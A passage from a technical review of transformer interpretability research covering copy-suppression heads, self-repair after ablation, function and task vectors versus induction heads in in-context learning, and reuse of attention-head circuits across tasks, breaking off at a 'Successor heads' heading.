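The gap between the last two rows arises because head 10.7 worsens the model's prediction almost as often as it improves it, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average change in loss. When the researchers counted the size of every change regardless of direction, copy suppression explained less than half. Part of the reason is that changes in the scores of very unlikely tokens affect the loss but hardly affect the divergence, and the ablation removes these changes.

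A more serious problem is that the same ablation preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but that is less impressive when heads that don't mainly suppress copies can score above 50%.

The 95.2% figure also overstates how well the second step is understood. That ablation selects tokens by how strongly the model predicts them but leaves the head's attention to them unchanged. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the part of the query that encodes each token's prediction, which preserved 25% of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for every token raised this to 61%. The head does mostly attend to predicted tokens, but something else in the query, which the researchers could not identify, helps direct it there.

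### From two labels to one

If copy suppression explains the name task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 should attend to "Mary" because the name movers have predicted it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the signal from the name movers with one from sentences containing three different names. The two heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John", with a difference of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. In a separate test, strengthening the part of the query that encodes "Mary" made the heads attend more to "Mary".

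The explanation predicts that the same heads should cause anti-induction on repeated text. Induction heads predict the next token of the repeated sequence, and a copy-suppression head then finds that token earlier in the text and lowers its logit. The researchers scored heads from several model families on both the name task and repeated random tokens. Among heads that suppressed the right answer on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 ranked first for suppression on both. Random tokens contain no names, so an explanation specific to names could not have predicted this.

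Copy suppression therefore absorbs both narrower descriptions, at least in GPT-2 Small. It predicts which token the heads attend to, explains why they lower the correct answer's score, and also holds on text unrelated to either task. There is less evidence for other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three heads that most lowered the correct name's score. The researchers also found suppressing heads in models as large as Pythia-6.9B, but did not determine how they work.

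In Llama-2 7B and 13B, individual heads had much weaker effects, and some suppressed copying in web text but not on repeated random tokens. On the name task, heads no longer divided into those that raise the correct name's score and those that lower it, so these models probably perform the task differently.

### Why the model recovers from losing a head

Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues observed after ablating the name movers. The ablation weakens the prediction of "Mary" that heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond to, so they lower its score less, which offsets part of the drop caused by losing the name movers.

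To measure this, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y). The share of self-repair that comes from component c is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all components after the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%.

The backup name movers contribute to the rest, and copy suppression can't explain them because they respond in the opposite way:

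| | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads | Attend to it more | Lower its logit |
| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raise its logit |

Ablating the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. The two groups also seem to respond to different signals. Removing the part of the name movers' output that encodes the prediction "Mary" had little effect on most backup heads. Some other part of that output must normally suppress them, and its content is unknown.

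Self-repair can happen even without any later head. Before a transformer calculates its logits, layer normalisation rescales the final vector. If an ablation makes that vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) showed this with head 11.10 of Pythia-160M. The head is in the last layer, and the model runs each layer's attention heads and feed-forward block in parallel, so no other component comes after the head and the rescaling must cause the recovery.

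Copy-suppression heads can also compensate for one another. If head 10.7 has already lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 attends less to that token. Ablating head 10.7 therefore makes head 11.10 suppress more, so a researcher who ablates only one of them will underestimate their combined effect.

### Why would training produce such a head?

McDougall and colleagues focus on what head 10.7 does and offer only tentative ideas about why it exists. The head may correct for earlier heads that copy too readily. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so crude copying is useful, and a later head can remove some of the errors it causes.

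Head 10.7 may also keep the model from becoming overconfident, similar to the hedging that Wang and colleagues speculated about. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but this one spreads it out and makes the model less overconfident overall. However, this is its effect in the trained model, and the head might have formed for another reason.

A third possibility is that the head counteracts a tendency to predict the current token again. Models like GPT-2 have this tendency because they use the same matrix to encode tokens and to score predictions. The Pythia models use separate matrices and still have suppressing heads, although weaker ones, so this can't be the whole reason.

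The explanation also doesn't specify when the head acts or how strongly. Text often repeats words, so a head that always suppressed repetition would make predictions worse. *Case Study*, an online review of the evidence, notes that nobody has determined which copying the head suppresses and which it permits. The review also raises the possibility that the head corrects predictions more generally and that copying is the most common case. Copy suppression leaves 23.1% of the head's effect unexplained, and that portion could include other kinds of correction.

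### Copying develops before suppression in Pythia

If suppression corrects for crude copying, copying should develop first. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, on the name task during training. Early on, all three temporarily scored the repeated name, "John", higher than the correct one. At its lowest point, the smallest model scored the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its general ability to predict text kept improving during this period. Neither name was usually the model's top prediction at that stage, so the result shows only which of the two it scored higher.

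Researchers selected heads whose removal helped the model, then tested them on new names and sentences. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name improved the logit difference in all three models, by 0.29 to 0.80. The researchers also changed the name that the heads read at the first "John", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The heads then raised the score of the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy the name they read.

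Next, they looked in each finished model for the head that contributes most to preferring the correct name. In all three, this head attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. At the low point, it was almost inactive. Dahiya and Blondin then took the head's weights from the finished model and inserted them into the early one:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
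| Attention to second "John", low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to second "John", finished model | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Logit difference, low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Logit difference, with transplanted head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Logit difference, finished model | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

Transplanting one head was enough to reverse the early preference in every model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 10.7% of the improvement. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left the 160M and 410M models below 50% accuracy, so the head must learn a new computation during training rather than just become stronger. The rest of the improvement comes from other components. In the 410M model, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share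 to 88.1%.

These heads have a similar effect to head 10.7, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether they meet the full definition of copy suppression. The heads clearly perform the third step, since they lower the logit of the name they attend to. The first step is plausible at the low point, when other heads are copying "John". It is less certain in the finished models, where removing those copying heads no longer reliably helps.

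The main gap in the evidence is at the second step. A copy-suppression head would attend to "John" because earlier layers predict it, but these heads might attend to "John" because the name occurs twice. Some evidence supports the repetition explanation. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output for a sentence without the repetition, head 8.9's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68. But the repetition could still act indirectly, by making earlier layers predict "John" more strongly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the prediction of "John" from the head's query and see whether its attention changes.

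The timing fits the idea that suppression corrects for copying. In a 160M model with more frequent snapshots, a group of copying heads was measurably harmful by step 1,800 of training, and a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only by step 6,000. Two separately trained GPT-2 models also developed their suppressing heads late. But the order alone doesn't show that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin note that showing that would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

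### Other heads that subtract

Researchers have found suppression in larger models and on other tasks, again with less evidence about what triggers it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined factual questions with several answers. As a model lists the answers, attention to those it has already given lowers their logits in the late layers, which helps the model avoid repeating them. Most heads contributed to both promoting and suppressing answers, so the suppression does not come from a few specialised heads like 10.7.

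*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the original answer when a question contains a negation. Restoring their outputs to their values without the negation shifted the model's preference back by 21.4% of the gap, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Copy suppression could be involved, since the model would otherwise predict the original answer. But the heads could also respond to the negation itself.

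In small artificial models, similar-looking heads can work differently. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes an "anti-induction" head in a model that has to choose between two labels in its prompt. The model copies both labels and then subtracts the wrong one, so the head helps it find the answer by elimination.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a head that looks even more like head 10.7. They trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in the training lists were close together, one head learned to copy the next number in order, and the other learned to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. They called the second head copy-suppressing because its OV circuit has the same negative diagonal as head 10.7's.

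The two heads are in the same layer, however, so the suppressing head has no access to the copying head's prediction, and the second step of copy suppression can't take place. The suppressing head attends to the same numbers because its QK circuit is similar. Ablating it left the model's accuracy unchanged but made its predictions slightly less confident, so the head had been raising confidence, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers it.

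Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that both heads adjust the model's confidence to match its accuracy, lowering it where the model makes many errors and raising it where the model is nearly always right. They also suggest why the head in their model forms. Sorting these lists barely requires a second head, and training penalises large weights, so the second head shrinks until it only slightly corrects the first. That could not explain head 10.7, which affects GPT-2 Small's confidence more than any other head.

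## Do induction heads or function vectors carry out learning from examples in the prompt?

People often show a language model a task by listing examples, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Egypt:". A capable model answers "Cairo", but a literal induction head can't, because it only copies text from the prompt and "Cairo" isn't there. Olsson and colleagues proposed that in large models, most learning from examples is carried out by looser induction heads, which match similar text rather than only identical text. In 2023, two teams found another possible mechanism, a single vector inside the model that encodes the task.

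### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that carry information about which task the examples show. For country to capital, their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that pair countries with their correct capitals, and average each head's output at the last token. The countries vary from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, including the task.
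2. Shuffle the capitals, as in "France: Lima, Japan: Paris, Peru: Tokyo, Egypt:". The examples no longer show a consistent relation, and "Cairo" becomes less likely.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head and average the results over many tasks.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs from step 1. The sum is the *function vector* for country to capital.

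If p̃ is a shuffled prompt, y is the right answer and ā_h is the average output of head h on intact prompts, the effect of head h on that prompt is

P(y | p̃, with h set to ā_h) − P(y | p̃)

and the function vector is v = Σ ā_h, summed over the chosen heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues chose ten. The same ten heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ.

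To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested it on prompts with no examples and on prompts with shuffled ones. These are averages over six tasks:

| Model | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
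| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten intact examples, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces those examples. In GPT-J, the score is well below 100% when the prompt has no examples. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer expected, and the higher scores in the last column suggest that the vector carries less of this information than the examples do.

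The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gives the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

The same country–capital vector has to work for every country, so it can't contain "Cairo", and the model must still retrieve the capital. Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which fits this explanation because few layers then remain to retrieve the capital.

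Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got a similar result with a simpler method, using the model's whole internal vector at one position instead of the outputs of selected heads. For example, they ran the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then ran it on "Corn →" and substituted the saved vector at that arrow. The saved vector contains nothing about corn, and the second prompt contains no examples, so the task has to come from the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reach with examples. Without either the examples or the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

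The researchers also inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples showed the task "give the last item of the list", and the vector was for "give the first item". The model gave the first item 78% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 95% of the time. Later layers could still attend to the examples, but the inserted vector mostly determined the answer.

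These *task vectors* show that the model compresses simple tasks into one internal state. They don't show which heads do this, because the saved vector includes everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. Hendel and colleagues left open how the model forms and uses the vector. Function vectors are more useful for the comparison with induction heads because they come from particular heads.

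The ten GPT-J heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would attend to the same tokens, so the two kinds of head are easy to confuse on the prompts that researchers use to study learning from examples. On other text with repeated tokens, some of the ten heads don't attend as induction heads do.

### Removing one kind of head at a time

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores:

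- The *induction score* is the prefix-matching score, measured on a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice.
- The *function-vector score* is the effect that Todd and colleagues measured, the rise in the probability of the right answer on shuffled prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In Llama 2 7B, each group has about 20 of the 1,024 heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

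The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. A researcher who ablates many heads with high induction scores will therefore also ablate heads that help build function vectors.

In the main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and measured its *few-shot accuracy*, the share of questions it answers correctly after a few examples, in this case ten. The questions came from 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads.

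They first ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type. Both groups mattered more than random heads, and function-vector heads mattered most. The difference shrank as they ablated more heads, but by then the two sets shared many heads. They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when ablating function-vector heads.

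With the exclusions, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The token-loss measure, which compares predictions late and early in a text, was instead affected more by ablating induction heads than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference narrowed in larger models.

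The few-shot accuracy test somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage without removing it. The result also applies only while the best function-vector heads are intact. It shows that the model can do without its other induction heads, but not that function-vector heads can work without information from earlier heads.

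### Why the two accounts seemed to conflict

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure. Researchers had used "in-context learning" to mean both learning a task from examples and predicting late tokens better than early ones. Copying contributes much more to the second, because ordinary text often repeats itself. In the training text for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 31.7% of tokens completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same text, so an induction head could predict all of them by copying.

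The same study recalculated the token-loss measure using only positions where copying would not give the right token. On this measure, an ordinary model did not improve suddenly during training. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mainly from copying, so it is poor evidence about when models learn to answer "Cairo".

Induction scores and function vector scores are correlated, which added to the confusion about which heads carry out few-shot learning. Earlier studies found that ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, and Yin and Steinhardt found the same before they excluded heads that also had high function vector scores. Most of that effect came from heads that scored high on both measures.

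The difference between the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads on few-shot accuracy also grew with model size, for reasons that are still unclear. The effects were similar in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, which has six layers, the same as the largest models in which Olsson and colleagues ablated heads. Function-vector scores were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B and low in Llama 2 7B, so they did not rise steadily with size.

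Both sets of measurements can therefore be correct. Induction heads account for much of the improvement in prediction over a long text, while function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks, at least up to 7 billion parameters. These results contradict the claim that literal induction heads account for most of the learning in both cases. Function-vector heads also attend to earlier answers, so one could keep the claim by calling them a loose kind of induction head, but that label would not explain why ablating the two kinds of head has different results.

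### Do function-vector heads develop from induction heads?

A model may need induction heads during training even if it can do without most of them once trained. Yin and Steinhardt followed the seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

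Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectural explanations. Models may first learn induction as an early version of the function-vector mechanism, then stop using it once they learn something better. Or some heads may carry out both mechanisms, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second doesn't easily explain why ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

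The order of events alone doesn't establish either explanation. A more direct test is to interfere with induction during training and check whether function-vector heads still form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* did this with a training method called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX changes which tokens the model learns to predict. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" twice, the second "Dursley" stays in the input but doesn't count towards the loss, because an induction head could have copied it. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model this way and an ordinary model on the same text. To check that any difference came from which tokens they left out of the loss, rather than how many, they also trained a third model with the same number left out at random.

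After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the model with random omissions and 13.3% for the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model was still far behind at the end of training. Only one of its 128 heads ever put more than 80% of its attention where an induction head should, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, with five examples each. Some of these tasks, such as classifying reviews, have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples anyway. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which none of the examples had the right answer.

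| Tasks | Examples may include the right answer: ordinary | HAPAX | Examples never include it: ordinary | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from a passage (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

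The HAPAX model did about as well overall as the ordinary model in the first version and better in the second. On the country-to-capital task, it scored 42.3% in both versions, while the ordinary model scored 29.6% in the first and 30.7% in the second. The ordinary model's score on passages fell sharply when the right answer was missing from the examples, which means that much of that score must have come from repeating labels.

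The second version favors the HAPAX model, though. HAPAX training leaves out every position where copying would have worked, so when the current token has appeared before, the model is trained only on next tokens that have never followed it in that text. This teaches the model to avoid copying, which helps when the right answer is never among the examples. If there are only two labels, all five examples have the wrong one, and a model can succeed by picking the other. The HAPAX model's higher scores are therefore weak evidence that it learns better from examples.

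Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them did more damage than ablating the heads with the most induction-like attention. Function-vector heads can therefore form without many strong induction heads. But some copying survived, so weak induction might still help them develop. The evidence comes mainly from one training run at a billion parameters, though two further runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. Both models did poorly on many of the tasks.

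The previous-token heads may be more important than the induction heads they feed. Ablating just two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually. Induction and function vectors could therefore both rely on an earlier step but not on each other.

Small networks provide a clear example of this. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. A table of probabilities determined which symbol was likely to follow which, and the researchers varied the number of tables in the training data. A network could predict the next symbol in two ways:

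- With an induction head, it looks up what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. This works even for tables it has never seen.
- With a task vector, it averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence, identifies which training table they came from, and uses what it has memorised about that table.

In both circuits, the first layer attends to the previous symbol. The second layer searches for matches in one circuit and averages over the whole sequence in the other. When the researchers took the average from a sequence made with one table and patched it into a sequence made with another, the network's predictions followed the table the average came from.

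With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks formed the task-vector circuit without forming an induction head. With more tables, an induction head formed first, and the task-vector circuit later replaced it unless there were more than about 7,000 tables, by the researchers' estimate. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the 94-table threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it about tenfold. The two circuits compete, and which one wins depends on which becomes useful sooner.

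The middle range resembles what Yin and Steinhardt saw in Pythia, where induction comes first and function vectors later. But in Gibson and colleagues' networks, the task-vector circuit can also form alone, so that order doesn't mean that one circuit needs the other. Language models may differ, but the order alone can't settle whether one circuit needs the other there. A weaker version of the first conjecture remains plausible. A head that already attends to earlier answers may be a convenient starting point for a function-vector head, even if it is not the only one.

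### Heads that support the answer and heads that suppress it

Function-vector heads may be a mixed group. The standard method selects heads whose average outputs raise the probability of the right answer, so it tends to miss heads that respond to the task but lower that probability. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for both kinds of head.

Wang tested three Pythia models on prompts with four examples. Each example gave two digits and a label, A or B, that followed a hidden rule, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7". One family of rules compared the digits with a threshold or with each other, and the other depended on whether their sum was divisible by a particular number. Wang selected heads whose effect on the answer changed with the labels, then changed the rule in the examples and measured whether each head moved the model towards the right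 label (a *writer*) or away from it (a *canceller*). Counting each combination of head and rule family separately, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers.

On new prompts, zeroing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M, on the threshold and comparison rules, ablating the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together barely changed it, so testing only the whole group would have made these heads look unimportant.

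Before any ablation, the models were only 55–61% accurate on these tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The results also depend on the method of ablation. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros, accuracy on the divisibility rules rose in all three models, although the average preference for the right label still fell. The signs of the two groups' average effects are more reliable than their effects on accuracy.

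A head's role can change between tasks, so "writer" and "canceller" describe what it does on a particular task. The heads that acted as cancellers on Pythia-410M's threshold and comparison rules also suppressed the right answer on country–capital prompts. On antonym prompts, the same group supported the right answer, and ablating the group lowered that answer's logit by 1.56.

Some cancellers could be copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that earlier layers predict. In 23 of the 27 cases, a writer in an earlier layer makes a prediction that a canceller could be responding to. Confirming this would require the test that McDougall and colleagues used on GPT-2 Small, which involves changing the earlier prediction and checking whether the head's attention follows it. Wang's selection method also differs from the standard one, and it is not yet clear how many cancellers are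 among the heads that build function vectors.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found a different division, between the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer and those that represent a concept most consistently when the format changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice. It ranked heads on both measures, and the two top-20 lists had almost no heads in common, although the heads came from similar layers. Patching between formats still picked out the function-vector heads. Saying that a head "encodes the task" can therefore mean either that it affects the answer or that its representation of the concept is stable across formats.

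### Known tasks and new ones

A language model has seen the relation between countries and their capitals many times in training, so the examples may only need to indicate which known relation to use. A rule that the model has never seen would require more than that.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, separated these cases in small transformers. In one experiment, each sequence recorded the rolls of a biased die. Three dice were common in training and many others were rare. When rolls came from one of the common dice, the model's internal vector hₜ after t rolls was approximately

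hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₜ,ₖ θₖ + ν

where μₜ is the average vector at that point, θₖ is the task vector for die k, and ν encodes the latest roll. The weights βₜ,ₖ add up to one and stay close to the probability, given the rolls so far, that die k produced them. After a few rolls the vector is a blend of the three task vectors, and with more rolls it approaches the right one.

A die outside the training set has no task vector of its own. If the model had trained on enough different dice, it could still predict the new die's rolls by tracking how often each number had come up. It stored these statistics in directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors.

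Yan and colleagues then removed each set of directions in turn, and did the same in models trained on linear regression and on sequences like those of Gibson and colleagues. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each removal erased. Figures above 100% mean the loss rose by more than context had lowered it.

| Experiment | Task-vector directions removed: common tasks | New tasks | Perpendicular directions removed: common tasks | New tasks |
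|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |
| Symbol sequences | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |

Each intervention disabled one ability and left the other nearly intact, which is strong evidence for two mechanisms in these models. It also suggests that task vectors retrieve what the model learned in training, while a separate mechanism gathers statistics from the prompt to handle what the model hadn't learned. For symbol sequences, an induction head is one way to gather those statistics, as in Gibson and colleagues' networks.

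The evidence from language models is weaker. In 12 pretrained models, Yan and colleagues compared familiar word tasks, such as translation and antonyms, with versions that added an unnatural change to the word or the answer. With more examples, the familiar tasks moved towards their task vectors, while in every model except Gemma-3-4B the unnatural ones stayed nearly perpendicular to them. They did not intervene on these models. It would be useful to ablate function-vector heads next, which should harm performance less on the unnatural tasks than on the familiar ones if the division holds.

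### What a single vector can't do

A single vector may also be too simple for some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like one example, formed by blending all the examples in the original prompt. They derived this from transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Such a model can learn to predict the output for a new input x from n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) as

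ŷ ∝ Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The prediction is a sum of the examples' outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to x. With several examples, different values of x can give more weight to different outputs. A task vector supplies only one blended pair (x\*, y\*), so the sum becomes y\* (x\* · x), and changing x changes only the prediction's size and sign along y\*. A single pair therefore can't represent a mapping whose outputs point in several independent directions.

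Dong and colleagues designed one-to-one mapping tasks that no such predictor can solve, and found that task vectors also fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that already contained examples improved performance on a range of tasks. But the formula can't fully explain how language models behave, because a single vector works for mapping countries to their capitals, even though the outputs vary a great deal. Later layers presumably look up the capital. The limit should matter most when the model has no stored relation to use.

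*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) supports the idea of a blend. It found that a function vector built from several examples is close to a weighted sum of each example's vector. Attention gives more weight to the examples that best reveal the task, so if a prompt is ambiguous between two tasks, an example that fits only one of them counts for more.

Representing several tasks takes more than one direction. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples in prompts about several factual relations, then restored part of Llama-3-8B's internal state. Restoring 68–73 of its 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, and restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. This rules out a single "task direction" shared by all the relations, but it is compatible with one vector per task, since vectors for different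 relations would point in different directions.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective function vectors came almost only from the colons that precede an answer, so the model doesn't seem to carry the task in this form throughout the prompt. The study could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples. It is unknown whether those models store the task differently or the extraction method misses it.

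For some sequences, there is no fixed task vector. Yan and colleagues hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens, so that predicting the next bracket could depend on a much earlier one. Even a running count of the open brackets left 58–84% of the variation in the model's internal state unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained. The model tracked the whole string, and its state changed with each new bracket instead of settling on one vector for the task.

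## Do different tasks use the same attention heads?

In GPT-J, the same ten heads build the function vector for every task that Todd and colleagues tested. If circuits for different tasks share parts in this way, explaining one circuit helps to explain others. Without any shared parts, researchers would need a separate circuit for every task, and the full collection would be about as hard to understand as the model itself.

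However, two tasks can use the same head for different computations. A head's QK and OV matrices are the same on every prompt, but its input depends on what earlier layers have written, and its effect depends on which later components read its output. Removing a head can therefore break both tasks even if it does something different in each. To show that it does the same thing in both, researchers have to use one task to predict how changing the head will affect the other.

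### Names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the name task with a second task, *coloured objects*, in GPT-2 Medium. Each coloured objects prompt starts with a solved example to show the format, then lists three objects, such as a green cup, a red ball and a black pen, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

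Path patching found the same groups of heads for the name task in GPT-2 Medium as in GPT-2 Small. The one difference is that the negative mover in GPT-2 Medium, head 19.1, lowers the logit of the repeated name instead of the correct one, which helps the model answer correctly.

For a question about the cup, the colour circuit has three steps:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads register that "cup" has appeared before.
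2. *Content-gatherer heads* attend from the last token to the question and bring over information about which object it concerns.
3. Mover heads attend to the colours and copy the one they attend to most.

When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left it at about 50%.

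Both circuits detect a repetition and use it to direct the mover heads. In the name task, the repetition marks a name to avoid, while in the colour task it marks the object to look up. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% by importance for at least one task, 25 (78%) did so for both. Of the other seven, three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover matter only for names, and three content gatherers matter only for colours.

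This overlap would mean little if any two tasks shared as much, so Merullo and colleagues examined two more tasks. The circuit for completing a date range with a later year had 18 components, of which four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, of which four were in both the colour and name circuits.

A shared head can have different effects in different tasks. Four of the mover heads in the capitals task are also used in the other two tasks, where they copy the word they attend to. In the capitals task, they attend to "France" but raise the logit of "Paris". Feed-forward blocks in earlier layers have already added information to the vector for "France", so the same OV circuit copies something different.

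### Repairing the colour circuit

The S-inhibition heads were active on the colour task but didn't help. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, instead of focusing on the two wrong colours. Head 19.1 attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, as heads often do when they aren't contributing to the output. Merullo and colleagues predicted that these four heads would function as usual if they attended to the right places, so they forced each head to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

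| Heads redirected | Accuracy on coloured objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The accuracies alone are weak evidence for a shared circuit. The researchers directed the heads to the wrong colours, which the model had failed to identify on its own. Head 19.1 also lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so redirecting it to those colours would improve accuracy regardless of what the rest of the circuit did.

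The change in the mover heads, which the researchers did not modify, is better evidence. In the name task, S-inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to a name. After the repair, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour held steady or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The S-inhibition heads therefore affected the movers as expected from the name circuit, even in a task without names.

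The overlap in individual heads shrinks in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's answer, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten name-task heads in GPT-2 XL did the same job on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover, which a count of shared top-ten heads would miss. Larger models probably have more heads that can do each job, and different tasks rely on different ones.

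### Successor heads

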